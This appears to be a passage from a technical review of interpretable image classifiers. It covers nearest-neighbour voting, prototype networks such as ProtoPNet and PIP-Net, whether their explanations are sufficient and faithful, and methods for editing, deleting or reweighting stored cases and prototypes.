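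A classifier can be designed to show which pixels contribute to the similarity between two images. *SIC*, a 2025 paper, describes a network that classifies an image by comparing its embedding with representative embeddings drawn from training images and adding up the similarity scores. The network can trace each score back to individual pixels. The resulting map explains a similarity that the classifier used, although a reader still has to interpret the highlighted pixels.

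### Explaining the vote by features

Feature attribution also works on the vote itself. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) show that a nearest-neighbour classifier is mathematically equivalent to a certain neural network. Methods that pass a prediction's score back through a network's layers to its inputs can therefore explain the vote. For the bank, they could estimate how much income and debt each contributed to a refusal.

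Barceló and colleagues study explanations using exact definitions. A counterfactual explanation is an input changed, preferably as little as possible, so that it gets a different result. In their example, a single-neighbour classifier correctly recognises a handwritten 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels makes the classifier read it as a 9, and those pixels show where the two digits differ.

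With equal weights, the system would approve the loan if the applicant earned £200 less or owed £200 more. The approved applicant, A, has a lower income and a higher debt than B, so either change moves the applicant towards A. These counterfactuals reveal a rule that no bank would defend and that neither neighbour's file would show. Dodge complains that explanations by cases ignore the boundary between the two decisions, and this example supports that complaint.

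The other kind is the sufficient explanation, a set of features that guarantees the result whatever values the other features have. The applicant's income of 40 is not sufficient for the refusal, because a higher debt would change the result. The debt of 10 is not sufficient on its own either. Only the two together are sufficient, so in this case the shortest sufficient explanation is the whole application.

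How hard these explanations are to compute depends on the distance measure. The table gives the results for a plain majority vote between two classes. "Fast" means that, for a fixed k, the computing time grows as a fixed power of the size of the data. "Hard" means that the problem is at least as difficult as NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input.

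| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | Checking that a set of features is sufficient | Finding the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ordinary straight-line distance) | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Sum of the absolute differences | Hard | Fast for one neighbour, hard for three or more | Hard |
| Number of yes-or-no features that differ | Hard | Fast for one neighbour, hard for three or more | Hard |

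With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two cases form a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. In the loan example, the line between approval and refusal is 16 × income − 18 × debt = 457. Flat boundaries divide the space into regions that standard optimisation methods can search, which makes Euclidean distance easier to use than the sum of absolute differences, whose boundaries bend.

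Even the fast methods become impractical as the number of neighbours, k, grows, because they go through the possible sets of neighbours. With 1,000 cases split evenly between two classes, there are 500 regions to search when k is 1 and about 2.6 trillion when k is 5. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for counterfactuals, the computation needed probably has to rise steeply with k under any method.

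A bank that wants a short sufficient explanation can settle for one that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, even if a smaller one exists. A program can find it by starting with all the features and dropping each in turn if the rest remain sufficient. This is fast whenever checking sufficiency is fast. The hardness results also concern the worst inputs, and many real ones are easier. In experiments with a single neighbour, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes on a laptop for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. The visual memory is much larger, with over a million cases, and usually consults ten or more neighbours.

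All these definitions assume that the reader can understand the features, as with incomes and pixels. For a vote over embeddings, a sufficient explanation would be a list of positions in the embedding, and a counterfactual would be a slightly different embedding that might not correspond to any photograph. To explain the prediction in terms of the photograph, an engineer would have to include the encoder in the calculation.

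## Networks that compare an input with learned prototypes

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with a limited set of typical examples, called prototypes, which it learns during training. The visual memory searches all its stored cases for each prediction. Rudin and colleagues point out that such a search can be slow, and that the nearest neighbours may be poor representatives of their class. A prototype network avoids the long search, and a person could in principle look through all its prototypes.

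The idea is older than deep learning. Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1995, also assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype. During training, it moves the nearest prototype towards the training example if the two belong to the same class, and away from it otherwise.

### From whole digits to parts of birds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a layer of prototypes into a deep network that classifies handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network measures the distance from these numbers to each of 15 prototypes, and a weighted sum of the distances gives the score for each digit. A decoder is trained to turn the 40 numbers back into an image, so it can also show each prototype as a picture. During training, two extra penalties keep every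 prototype close to some real example and every example close to some prototype.

The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly. An ordinary network of similar size reached 99.23%, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy. But digits are an easy test, and the decoder did not produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs.

Comparing whole images is also a poor way to recognise many things. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which resembles a strawberry pancake recipe in its topping and a plain cheesecake recipe in the rest. Comparing each part with a different precedent makes more sense.

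In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented ProtoPNet, a network that compares photographs with learned prototypes. These prototypes are parts of objects, such as a bird's head or wing. Each comes from a real training photograph, so the network needs no decoder to show it.

### The argument for interpretability by design

Both networks came from Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University and reflect a wider argument about how to build models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the usual practice of training a black box and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. A simpler model that reproduced the black box exactly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that agrees with it only 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell which explanations to trust.

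This argument is strong against explanations that try to copy a whole model, but weaker against those that make a limited claim about one prediction. For example, it can be exactly true of a black box that £200 less debt would have reversed a refusal.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin suggests that such results occur because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand.

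Rules about the pixels of a photograph would not be short or readable, so Rudin looks at how people explain what they see. An expert points to parts of the picture and says what they resemble. ProtoPNet explains its predictions the same way, and Rudin stresses that these explanations are "the actual computations of the model".

### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to tell apart 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species. The encoder divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and represents each patch by an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The network then compares all 49 patches with all 2,000 prototypes. If d is the distance between the embedding of a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

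similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small number that keeps the score finite when the two are identical. The score is about 0.7 when d² is 1 and about 4.6 when d² is 0.01, so close matches count for much more than distant ones.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities as the prototype's activation, so a prototype counts once however often the part appears. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the network predicts the species with the highest score. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototypical head of that species with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a similarity of 4.392. These and the other matches gave the red-bellied woodpecker the highest score.

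Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It rewards correct answers, pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all the patches away from prototypes of the wrong ones. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species. The third stage adjusts the weights in the sum, driving the weight between each prototype and every other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

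Projection connects prototypes to cases by making each prototype the embedding of part of a training photograph with a known label. Without it, a prototype would be a list of numbers that might correspond to nothing in the training data. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if it moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct species scores far enough above the others.

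The network's accuracy depended on the encoder. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same six encoders. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of them, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate with the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but a reader then has 30 prototypes per species to consider instead of ten. These results support Rudin's claim that the loss of accuracy can be small, but they don't show that it is always zero.

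### A penguin that fits the wrong explanation

Even 2,000 prototypes are too many to show with every prediction, so ProtoPNet's explanation lists only those with the highest activations, in practice about ten. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small invented example to show what can go wrong with this.

Soria and colleagues' network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It divides each picture into four patches and has five prototypes. They name the prototypes for the reader's convenience, but those in a real network would not come with names. The table gives the similarity of each patch to each prototype, the resulting activations and the weights.

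| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Activation (highest in column) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The score for an emperor penguin is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47. The score for a royal penguin is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network predicts "royal penguin". If the explanation lists only one prototype, it shows the royal beak, with an activation of 8. A reader who knows that the explanation lists the prototypes with the highest activations can infer that no other prototype has an activation above 8.

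A second picture has activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the strongest match at 8, so the same explanation fits, and the royal penguin again scores 115. But the emperor's beak and neck patch now match much more strongly, so the emperor scores 10 × 6 + 10 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 137 and the network predicts "emperor penguin".

The first explanation was faithful, because the beak supplied 80 of the 115 points. It was not sufficient, because the network gives a different answer for another picture that fits the same explanation.

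### How many prototypes are enough

Soria and colleagues apply the idea of a sufficient explanation to these networks. The facts that guarantee the prediction are now about how similar the input is to prototypes, instead of about income and debt.

Their simplest way to find a sufficient list of prototypes is the top-k method. A program lists the prototypes in order of activation, starting with the highest. The activation of any unlisted prototype must lie between zero and the lowest activation listed. For each rival class, the program gives each unlisted prototype the value in that range that most favors the rival. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is sufficient. If not, the program adds the next prototype and checks again.

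For the first penguin, a list with only the royal beak fails this test. The other four activations could be anything up to 8, and in the worst case the emperor would score 216 and the royal penguin 120. The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, with an activation of 3. Nothing below it can exceed 3, so in the worst case the emperor now scores 81 and the royal penguin 95, and the two prototypes together are sufficient. The second is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its low activation limits the remaining activations.

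Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average length of a sufficient list.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Car models | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
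| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flower species | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On average, a guarantee takes fewer than the customary ten prototypes only for the digits. It takes about an eighth of all the prototypes for birds and nearly all of them for CIFAR-100.

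From these averages, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for the networks they tested. This conclusion goes too far for cars, where correct predictions need 12.3 prototypes on average. A few very long lists could produce that average even if ten prototypes were enough for most photographs. The conclusion is much better supported for birds and flowers.

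Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones, on average eleven times as long for cars. This is probably because the winning class is often only just ahead when the network makes a mistake, so even weak evidence for a rival could change the result. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long list as a warning that a prediction is uncertain. This looks most promising for cars. For birds the averages are much closer, at 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones, so the length of a single list may not help a user much.

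They also tried to shorten the explanations using the triangle inequality, by which a patch's distance to one prototype limits its distance to all the others. For example, a patch very close to one prototype can't be close to another that is far from the first. This method lists comparisons between one patch and one prototype, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table. It needed 6.2 comparisons on average for digits and 671 for correctly classified birds. For wrongly classified birds, it needed all 98,000 comparisons between patches and prototypes.

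### Does sufficiency ask too much?

People rarely meet this standard themselves. A birdwatcher who says "it's a royal penguin, look at the beak" doesn't mention every feature that could have pointed to another species, and few people would call the explanation misleading.

The top-k test is also stricter than the definition. It lets every unlisted prototype have any activation in the permitted range, independently of the others. A real photograph is unlikely to match hundreds of parts of other birds as strongly as the list allows. A shorter list might therefore guarantee the answer for every real photograph, even though the program can't prove it. The figures in the table are best read as upper limits.

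Much of the explanation's length also comes from ruling out species that the user may not care about. A species' own ten prototypes supply most of its score, because training drives its weights on the other prototypes towards zero. But those ten don't show how the other 199 species scored. Someone who wants to know why the network chose a woodpecker over a particular similar bird could learn most of the reason from about twenty prototypes, ten for each species.

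A user who reads that a bird is a royal penguin because of its beak will expect the next bird with that beak to get the same answer. That expectation is justified only if the explanation is sufficient, meaning that the features it names guarantee the prediction. A doctor who learns the signs of a disease from a network's explanations would be making the same assumption. Users can safely read a list of ten prototypes as large contributions to the score, but not as a rule that determines the prediction.

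The demand is also easier to meet than the results for ProtoPNet suggest. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks and tested five of them on the bird photographs.

| Network | What it changes | Accuracy | Average top-k list | Share of its prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | – | 83.9% | 314 | 16% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Each prototype has its own width as well as a position | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
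| ProtoPool | Species share prototypes | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | Compares the angles of embeddings, not their distances | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | Few weights, none of them negative | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

PIP-Net's short lists follow from its design. The similarities between a patch and all the prototypes must add up to one, so if one prototype gets 0.9, the others can total only 0.1. Most of PIP-Net's weights are also zero, so most prototypes can't affect a given species' score. In ProtoPNet, every prototype keeps a small influence on every species, and hundreds of these small influences can together change the answer.

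The ranking isn't stable, however. On cat and dog breeds, PIP-Net's top-k lists averaged 131 prototypes, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet, although a method designed for PIP-Net's sparse weights cut them to 30. The ProtoPNets trained for the two papers needed 239 and 314 prototypes on the same kind of bird photographs. List length also varies widely between photographs. PIP-Net's average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so most of its lists are probably shorter than average and a few much longer. Removing surplus prototypes after training would shorten the lists for any of these networks.

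A designer who wants short guarantees can therefore get much closer to them while losing little or no accuracy on the birds. But even a guaranteed list helps a reader only if the prototypes resemble the parts they match.

### Similar to the network but not to people

ProtoPNet shows part of a new photograph beside part of an old one so that the reader can see the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) explain in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this requires the network to rate two patches as similar if, and only if, they look similar to a person. They show that the network sometimes rates patches as similar when they look different to a person, and sometimes rates patches as different when they look similar.

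In one experiment, researchers made changes to bird photographs that were too small for people to see. Before the changes, the network correctly matched a prototypical head to a bird's head. Afterward, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the right species, so a check of its accuracy would have missed the problem.

The second experiment is more worrying because something like it could happen by accident, for example if a team collected photographs of some species from a different website. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species with JPEG, the ordinary format for storing pictures, at a low quality setting. They then compared each test photograph of these species with its compressed copy. The two versions looked almost the same to people, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much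 lower for the uncompressed version, and accuracy fell as well.

The network had evidently learned to use compression artifacts as evidence of species, and in that training set they were good evidence. But the display showed one bird's head beside another, and readers could not tell from it that compression mattered.

Prototypes can expose other shortcuts of this kind. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such networks, describes a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions. Some photographs of benign lesions contained coloured patches, which never appeared beside malignant ones, and the network learned a patch as a prototype for "benign". Anyone who looked through the prototypes could see the mistake. Prototypes show a patch more clearly than compression, probably because a patch occupies one part of the picture while compression affects all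 of it. Lighting and the type of scanner are more like compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but accept that prototypes are often useful. They found that training on altered photographs made the network's matches more robust but made the network less accurate at naming birds. They are most concerned about medicine, because most people notice when a network confuses a head with a stomach, but few could spot an equally absurd match between two scans.

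*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports a bird classifier that kept 85% accuracy with car parts as its prototypes. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean.

These failures occur for the same reason that DINOv2 and CLIP disagree about which photographs are alike. The network measures similarity between embeddings, and although projection sets each prototype equal to the embedding of a real patch, it doesn't determine what that embedding represents.

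Another difficulty is that the boxes ProtoPNet draws on photographs may miss something that affected the match. ProtoPNet stretches its 7 by 7 grid of similarities over the whole picture and draws a rectangle around the strongest region, but the encoder computes the numbers for each square of the grid from a much larger area. Elhadri and colleagues describe a test that changes the background outside the box and measures whether the activation changes.

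A box can also be too large. In another of the survey's examples, a ProtoPNet learned prototypes for neighbourhoods with high and low house prices. Each box contained several things, so a reader could easily pick whichever one fitted an existing belief as the explanation.

### Replies and repairs

The designers accept part of this criticism. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a network may learn bad prototypes. In their example, a breast-scan classifier had a prototype of the text printed on some of the images. An opaque network could rely on the same text without anyone noticing, so making the mistake visible is an advantage of the design. However, removing the bad prototype can leave one class with fewer prototypes than the others and bias the network against that class.

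Other researchers have tried to make the similarity itself easier to understand. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of which visual characteristics matter for each of ProtoPNet's prototypes. The method is to change one characteristic of a photograph, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still responds. Another network, ProtoConcepts, shows several patches for each prototype so that a reader can look for what they have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture during training, so it can show that a match was based on colour, but it can't yet distinguish shape from texture.

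PIP-Net addresses the mismatch before it learns to classify, by training on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph so that the two copies get similar embeddings. This should make the embeddings less sensitive to differences that people ignore, as long as the alterations include them. For example, a network trained without compressed copies could still learn to rely on compression.

Another fault is that many prototypes are nearly the same. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) explains that the most distinctive part of an object is the most useful for classification, so training moves all the prototypes of a class towards it. Earlier networks added penalties for prototypes that were too alike, but the classification objective outweighed them. If a woodpecker's ten prototypes all show its red crown, a single reason for the prediction can look like ten.

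To remedy this, the paper builds the separation into the geometry of the embeddings instead of merely encouraging it. *Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) takes a similar approach, giving each prototype its own attention component so that different prototypes specialise in different features. Lin's network classified 81.69% of the bird photographs correctly. Researchers were still publishing repairs for this fault in September 2026, seven years after the survey's first paper on ProtoPNet, which suggests that the fault is hard to remove.

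Elhadri and colleagues note that a network trained twice on the same data, from different random starting points, may learn different prototypes. Each set of prototypes can faithfully explain the network that learned it, but a scientist who hopes to learn from them which features define a species should check whether the same prototypes appear in a second run.

*Engram Memory Network* (October 2026) aims for prototypes that visually resemble the input. It reports an average improvement in resemblance of 17.06% over the best earlier network across five image collections, using two automatic measures designed to approximate human judgments of similarity. The researchers did not ask people to judge the resemblance because they considered it impractical at that scale.

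An automatic score is a weak substitute here, since the original complaint was that computed similarity didn't match what people see. *ProtoSSL* (2026), a paper on prototypes for heart recordings, argues that researchers have to measure the match with human judgment separately for each model. Its network first learns typical patterns without the diagnoses, then links the patterns to them. The paper's tests with medical students suggest that this order can produce clearer examples, and that the patterns most useful for classification are not always the ones people recognise as typical of a disease. If that holds more widely, designers may have to choose between the prototypes that classify best and the ones that explain best.

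## Correcting and updating a system by editing its cases

A list of neighbours or prototypes can reveal a fault, such as a mislabelled grouse or a classifier that treats a coloured patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Advocates of case-based reasoning also claim that people can fix such faults by hand, and that a system learns from a new case as soon as someone stores it. Both claims are strong for a nearest-neighbour vote, as long as the fault is in the cases, not the encoder. They are weaker for prototype networks and weakest for language models that are given past cases before answering.

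### Adding cases

Geirhos and colleagues built a visual memory, a system that classifies a photograph by a vote among similar stored ones. They added photographs of 64 new classes from NINCO, a collection designed not to overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without further training, the system correctly classified about 87% of photographs from the new classes when choosing among all 1,064. Its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.

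A linear readout can't predict a new class until someone trains weights for it. Training a network on new data can also make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A vote among the nearest stored cases largely avoids this, because a new case affects only the inputs that have it among their nearest neighbours.

Much still depended on the encoder. The new photographs lay farther from their neighbours than ImageNet photographs did, so they were less familiar, but the encoder evidently placed photographs of the same class close together.

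Another experiment used iNaturalist, a collection covering 10,000 species of animals and plants. Geirhos and colleagues treated each species in turn as a new discovery. The memory held 50 photographs of every other species and between none and 50 of the new one. With no photographs of the new species, the system put it in the right genus 35.2% of the time. Adding five to ten made the system much better at naming the species. In this experiment, the system worked down from kingdom to species instead of using the plain vote. At each level, it chose the group whose distances to the new photograph were most similar to the distances within the group.

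Geirhos and colleagues also enlarged the memory to around a billion photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, rose only from 58.8% to 61.1%, still ten points below the linear readout. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, it rose from 62.8% to 73.7%. Another neural network had labelled the added photographs, because nobody could label a billion by hand. A reader can check a vote among these cases, but the only explanation for a case's label, such as "grouse", is that an opaque classifier assigned it.

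### Deleting cases

Deleting a photograph from the visual memory removes its vote but does not remove anything the encoder learned from it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest training the encoder on safe public data and keeping anything private in the memory.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, go further and train the encoder without any real photographs. It learns from abstract shapes and textures that short programs generate, so all of the system's information about real objects is in its case base. The table compares their best such encoder with the same kind of network trained on photographs. Places is a collection of scene photographs.

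| What the encoder learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Bird species | Flower species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes and textures | 37.9% | 27.1% | 75.2% |
| Places | 47.3% | 19.1% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 55.2% | 83.4% |

An operator who may have to delete ImageNet photographs can't use the encoder in the last row, so complete deletion lowers accuracy on ImageNet by at least 20 points here. Training on generated images lowers it by about ten more, which is worthwhile only if no real photographs are safe to train on. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace many of the errors to objects missing from the encoder's training data. For example, the encoder represented the hand and face of a dial as unrelated things, and then retrieved photographs with similar parts but the wrong label.

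They also measured how far the effects of a deletion spread. With these encoders, fewer than 0.6% of the 1.28 million stored ImageNet photographs (at most about 7,700) changed any test prediction when removed alone. This suggests that deleting a single photograph rarely has side effects, but the result doesn't extend to deleting groups. Removing every photograph of a rare bird would change many predictions, even if removing any one of them changed none.

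### Giving misleading cases less weight

Deletion is a blunt remedy for a case that is sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Geirhos and colleagues tried reducing the weight of such cases instead. They classified each ImageNet training photograph by a vote of its 100 nearest neighbours among the others, and counted how many wrong decisions each neighbour had contributed to. If a case contributed to n wrong decisions, where n is at least one, the system multiplies its later votes by

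reliability = 1.75 / (1 + n)

A case with no wrong decisions keeps its full weight in the vote. One wrong decision cuts that weight to 88%, ten cut it to 16% and a hundred to 2%. Reweighting the cases this way raised accuracy on the test photographs from 83.6% to 84.1%, or about 250 more correct answers in 50,000. Deleting the 26,257 worst cases instead raised it only to 83.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues show one decision that the new weights corrected. The five nearest photographs all looked like sensible matches, but they had four different labels. The two nearest had contributed to wrong decisions before, so the new weights reduced their votes, and the prediction changed to the correct class. The table uses invented labels to show how small a change in weights can be enough to correct a prediction.

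| Rank | Label | Normal weight | Earlier wrong decisions | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.333 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 2 | B | 0.250 | 1 | 0.219 |
| 3 | C | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | D | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 5 | D | 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 |

With the normal weights, A beats D by 0.333 to 0.310, but the new weights lower A's score to 0.292, so D wins. A reader can still check the sum, but the change comes from votes on other photographs, which the system would also have to show.

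The formula also ignores correct decisions. A photograph that contributed to a thousand right answers and ten wrong ones loses as much weight as one that contributed to ten wrong answers and no right ones. A correctly labelled photograph of a partridge that looks like a grouse will also lose weight, which may make the system worse at recognising other unusual partridges. The method improves accuracy on average, but a person still has to decide which labels are wrong.

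### Removing prototypes by hand

Prototypes are harder to edit than cases, because training fits the encoder, the prototypes and the weights to one another. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for editing them called ProtoPDebug. A person looks at each prototype on the training images that match it best and marks it to be forgotten or kept. The program then trains the network further, penalising prototypes that resemble the forbidden ones and rewarding those that resemble the approved ones. Reviewing the prototypes is quick, but the network still needs retraining, and the penalty discourages a bad prototype without ruling it out.

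In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of three bird species. With one correction for each colour, the network did as well as one trained on clean photographs. Natural backgrounds were harder to correct for. After a user rejected tree branches as a prototype for one species, the network learned a chain in the background instead. It took two rounds of corrections to make every prototype acceptable.

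They also tried to correct a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from marks left by the imaging process. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed infections and false alarms, rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from other collections. This is a large improvement, but the corrected network still detects COVID-19 poorly.

A newer tool, Proto-RSet, avoids most of the retraining. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, start from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation, on which Rudin also relies, that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They freeze the encoder and prototypes and consider only the weights that turn prototype activations into class scores. If w\* is the best set of weights, the training error of another set w is approximately

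error(w) ≈ error(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where H is a matrix that describes how steeply the error rises in each direction. All the sets of weights below a chosen error limit therefore form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around w\*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The program picks new weights from that slice in seconds. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, it warns the user that the network can't do without the prototype.

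Donnelly and colleagues asked 31 people from a crowdworking site to clean up a bird classifier trained on photographs with coloured squares. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average. The researchers then removed the same prototypes with other methods.

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
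| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied much more than Proto-RSet's, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7. Also, some "removed" prototypes still influenced the scores after the last layer was retrained, and Proto-RSet rules this out.

Even a clean removal has side effects. In one example, removing a single prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, very different one. Because one requested change can also alter how the network uses other prototypes, the user should review those that remain. The frozen encoder also still represents the coloured squares, so a prototype that looks unrelated to them may still respond to them.

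Donnelly and colleagues also refined a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, ten of which either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that removing the tenth would do too much damage, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They rightly present this as a success for the warning, but the recommended classifier still depends on a prototype they had judged unsound, so a hospital in that position needs better training images more than a better editing tool.

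### When the encoder is at fault

The nearest-neighbour vote is attractive in medicine because a hospital could add its own labelled images without training a network and delete a patient's images on request. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the vote on MedMNIST, a set of standard medical image collections, using encoders that had learned only from generated shapes. On seven of the ten collections tested, the vote matched or beat the best result that MedMNIST's creators had reported for conventionally trained networks. On retinal scans, the vote was up to 92.9% accurate, compared with 77.6% for the best of those networks.

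On the tissue collection, however, the vote reached only 58.7%, compared with 70.3% for the conventional network. An encoder trained on ImageNet photographs did no better, at 57.0%. Probably neither kind of encoder represents the differences that matter in those images, and relabelling or deleting cases can't add that information. None of these tests measures how the vote would perform in a clinic, where scanners and patients differ from those in the benchmark.

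Data also change after a system goes into use, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough change may require a new encoder. Embeddings from two encoders are not comparable, so the operator would have to run every stored image through the new one. For ImageNet, this takes only about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor with the small network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used. But it requires the original images, which the operator may not have kept. Every case would also have different neighbours, so the operator would have to recalculate the reliability weights and check whether earlier corrections still work.

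### Keeping a growing case base in order

A system that stores every new case eventually has too many. In the 1990s the main worry was speed, because searching a large case base could take more time than its cases saved. Researchers called this the swamping problem. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) showed that the obvious remedy, deleting the least useful cases, could ruin a system.

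Cases differ in what the system would lose without them. A pivotal case can solve problems that no other stored case can. An auxiliary case lies in a crowded area, where another case can solve every problem it can, so deleting it only makes the system slower. Between these extremes are groups of interchangeable cases, and the system needs to keep one from each group. Pivotal cases tend to be unusual, so the system seldom uses them, and a policy that deletes rarely used cases may remove them.

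Smyth and Keane tested this on a small system for valuing houses. It started with 50 cases that together could solve all 160 test problems, and it could store up to 75. Once the store was full, the system had to delete a case before it could add another. Deleting the cases with the smallest expected time savings reduced the share of problems it could solve to 80%, while random deletion reduced it to 86%. Smyth and Keane's own policy, which deletes auxiliary cases first and pivotal cases last, kept it at 100%. By their count, 27 of the original 50 cases would have been enough. *Remembering to Add* proposes choosing which cases to add instead of which to delete.

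The house-valuation system is tiny, and the policy assumes that future problems will resemble the stored cases. The warning about unusual cases still applies to classifiers, where the damage is harder to notice. A house-valuation system fails when it has no suitable case, but a nearest-neighbour vote always gives an answer. If someone deletes the only photographs of a rare bird, the classifier will name another species.

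Speed is now a much smaller problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that modern software can search ten million stored embeddings in under 0.03 milliseconds. Today, the stronger reason to prune a case base is that some cases are wrong, out of date or in conflict with one another.

Cases can conflict even when all of them are recorded correctly. For example, a bank that relaxed its lending rules last year will have similar applicants with opposite outcomes. The newer cases should count for more, but the vote will not weight them that way unless someone adds a rule about dates.

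A system that is easy to edit is also easy to tamper with. In a vote among five neighbours, anyone who can store five near-copies of a photograph under a false label can decide how the system classifies that photograph. Bontempelli and colleagues warn of the same danger for prototypes and recommend letting only trusted people make corrections. Operators of a case base can also rerun past inputs before accepting an edit and list the predictions that would change. This takes little compute for a vote, because the embeddings stay the same and a new case can change a prediction only if it is closer to the input than one of the current neighbours.

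### Changing the network instead

The alternatives to editing cases all change a network's weights. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. Model editing alters selected weights to change a particular fact or behaviour. Unlearning tries to produce the network that would have resulted from training without certain examples.

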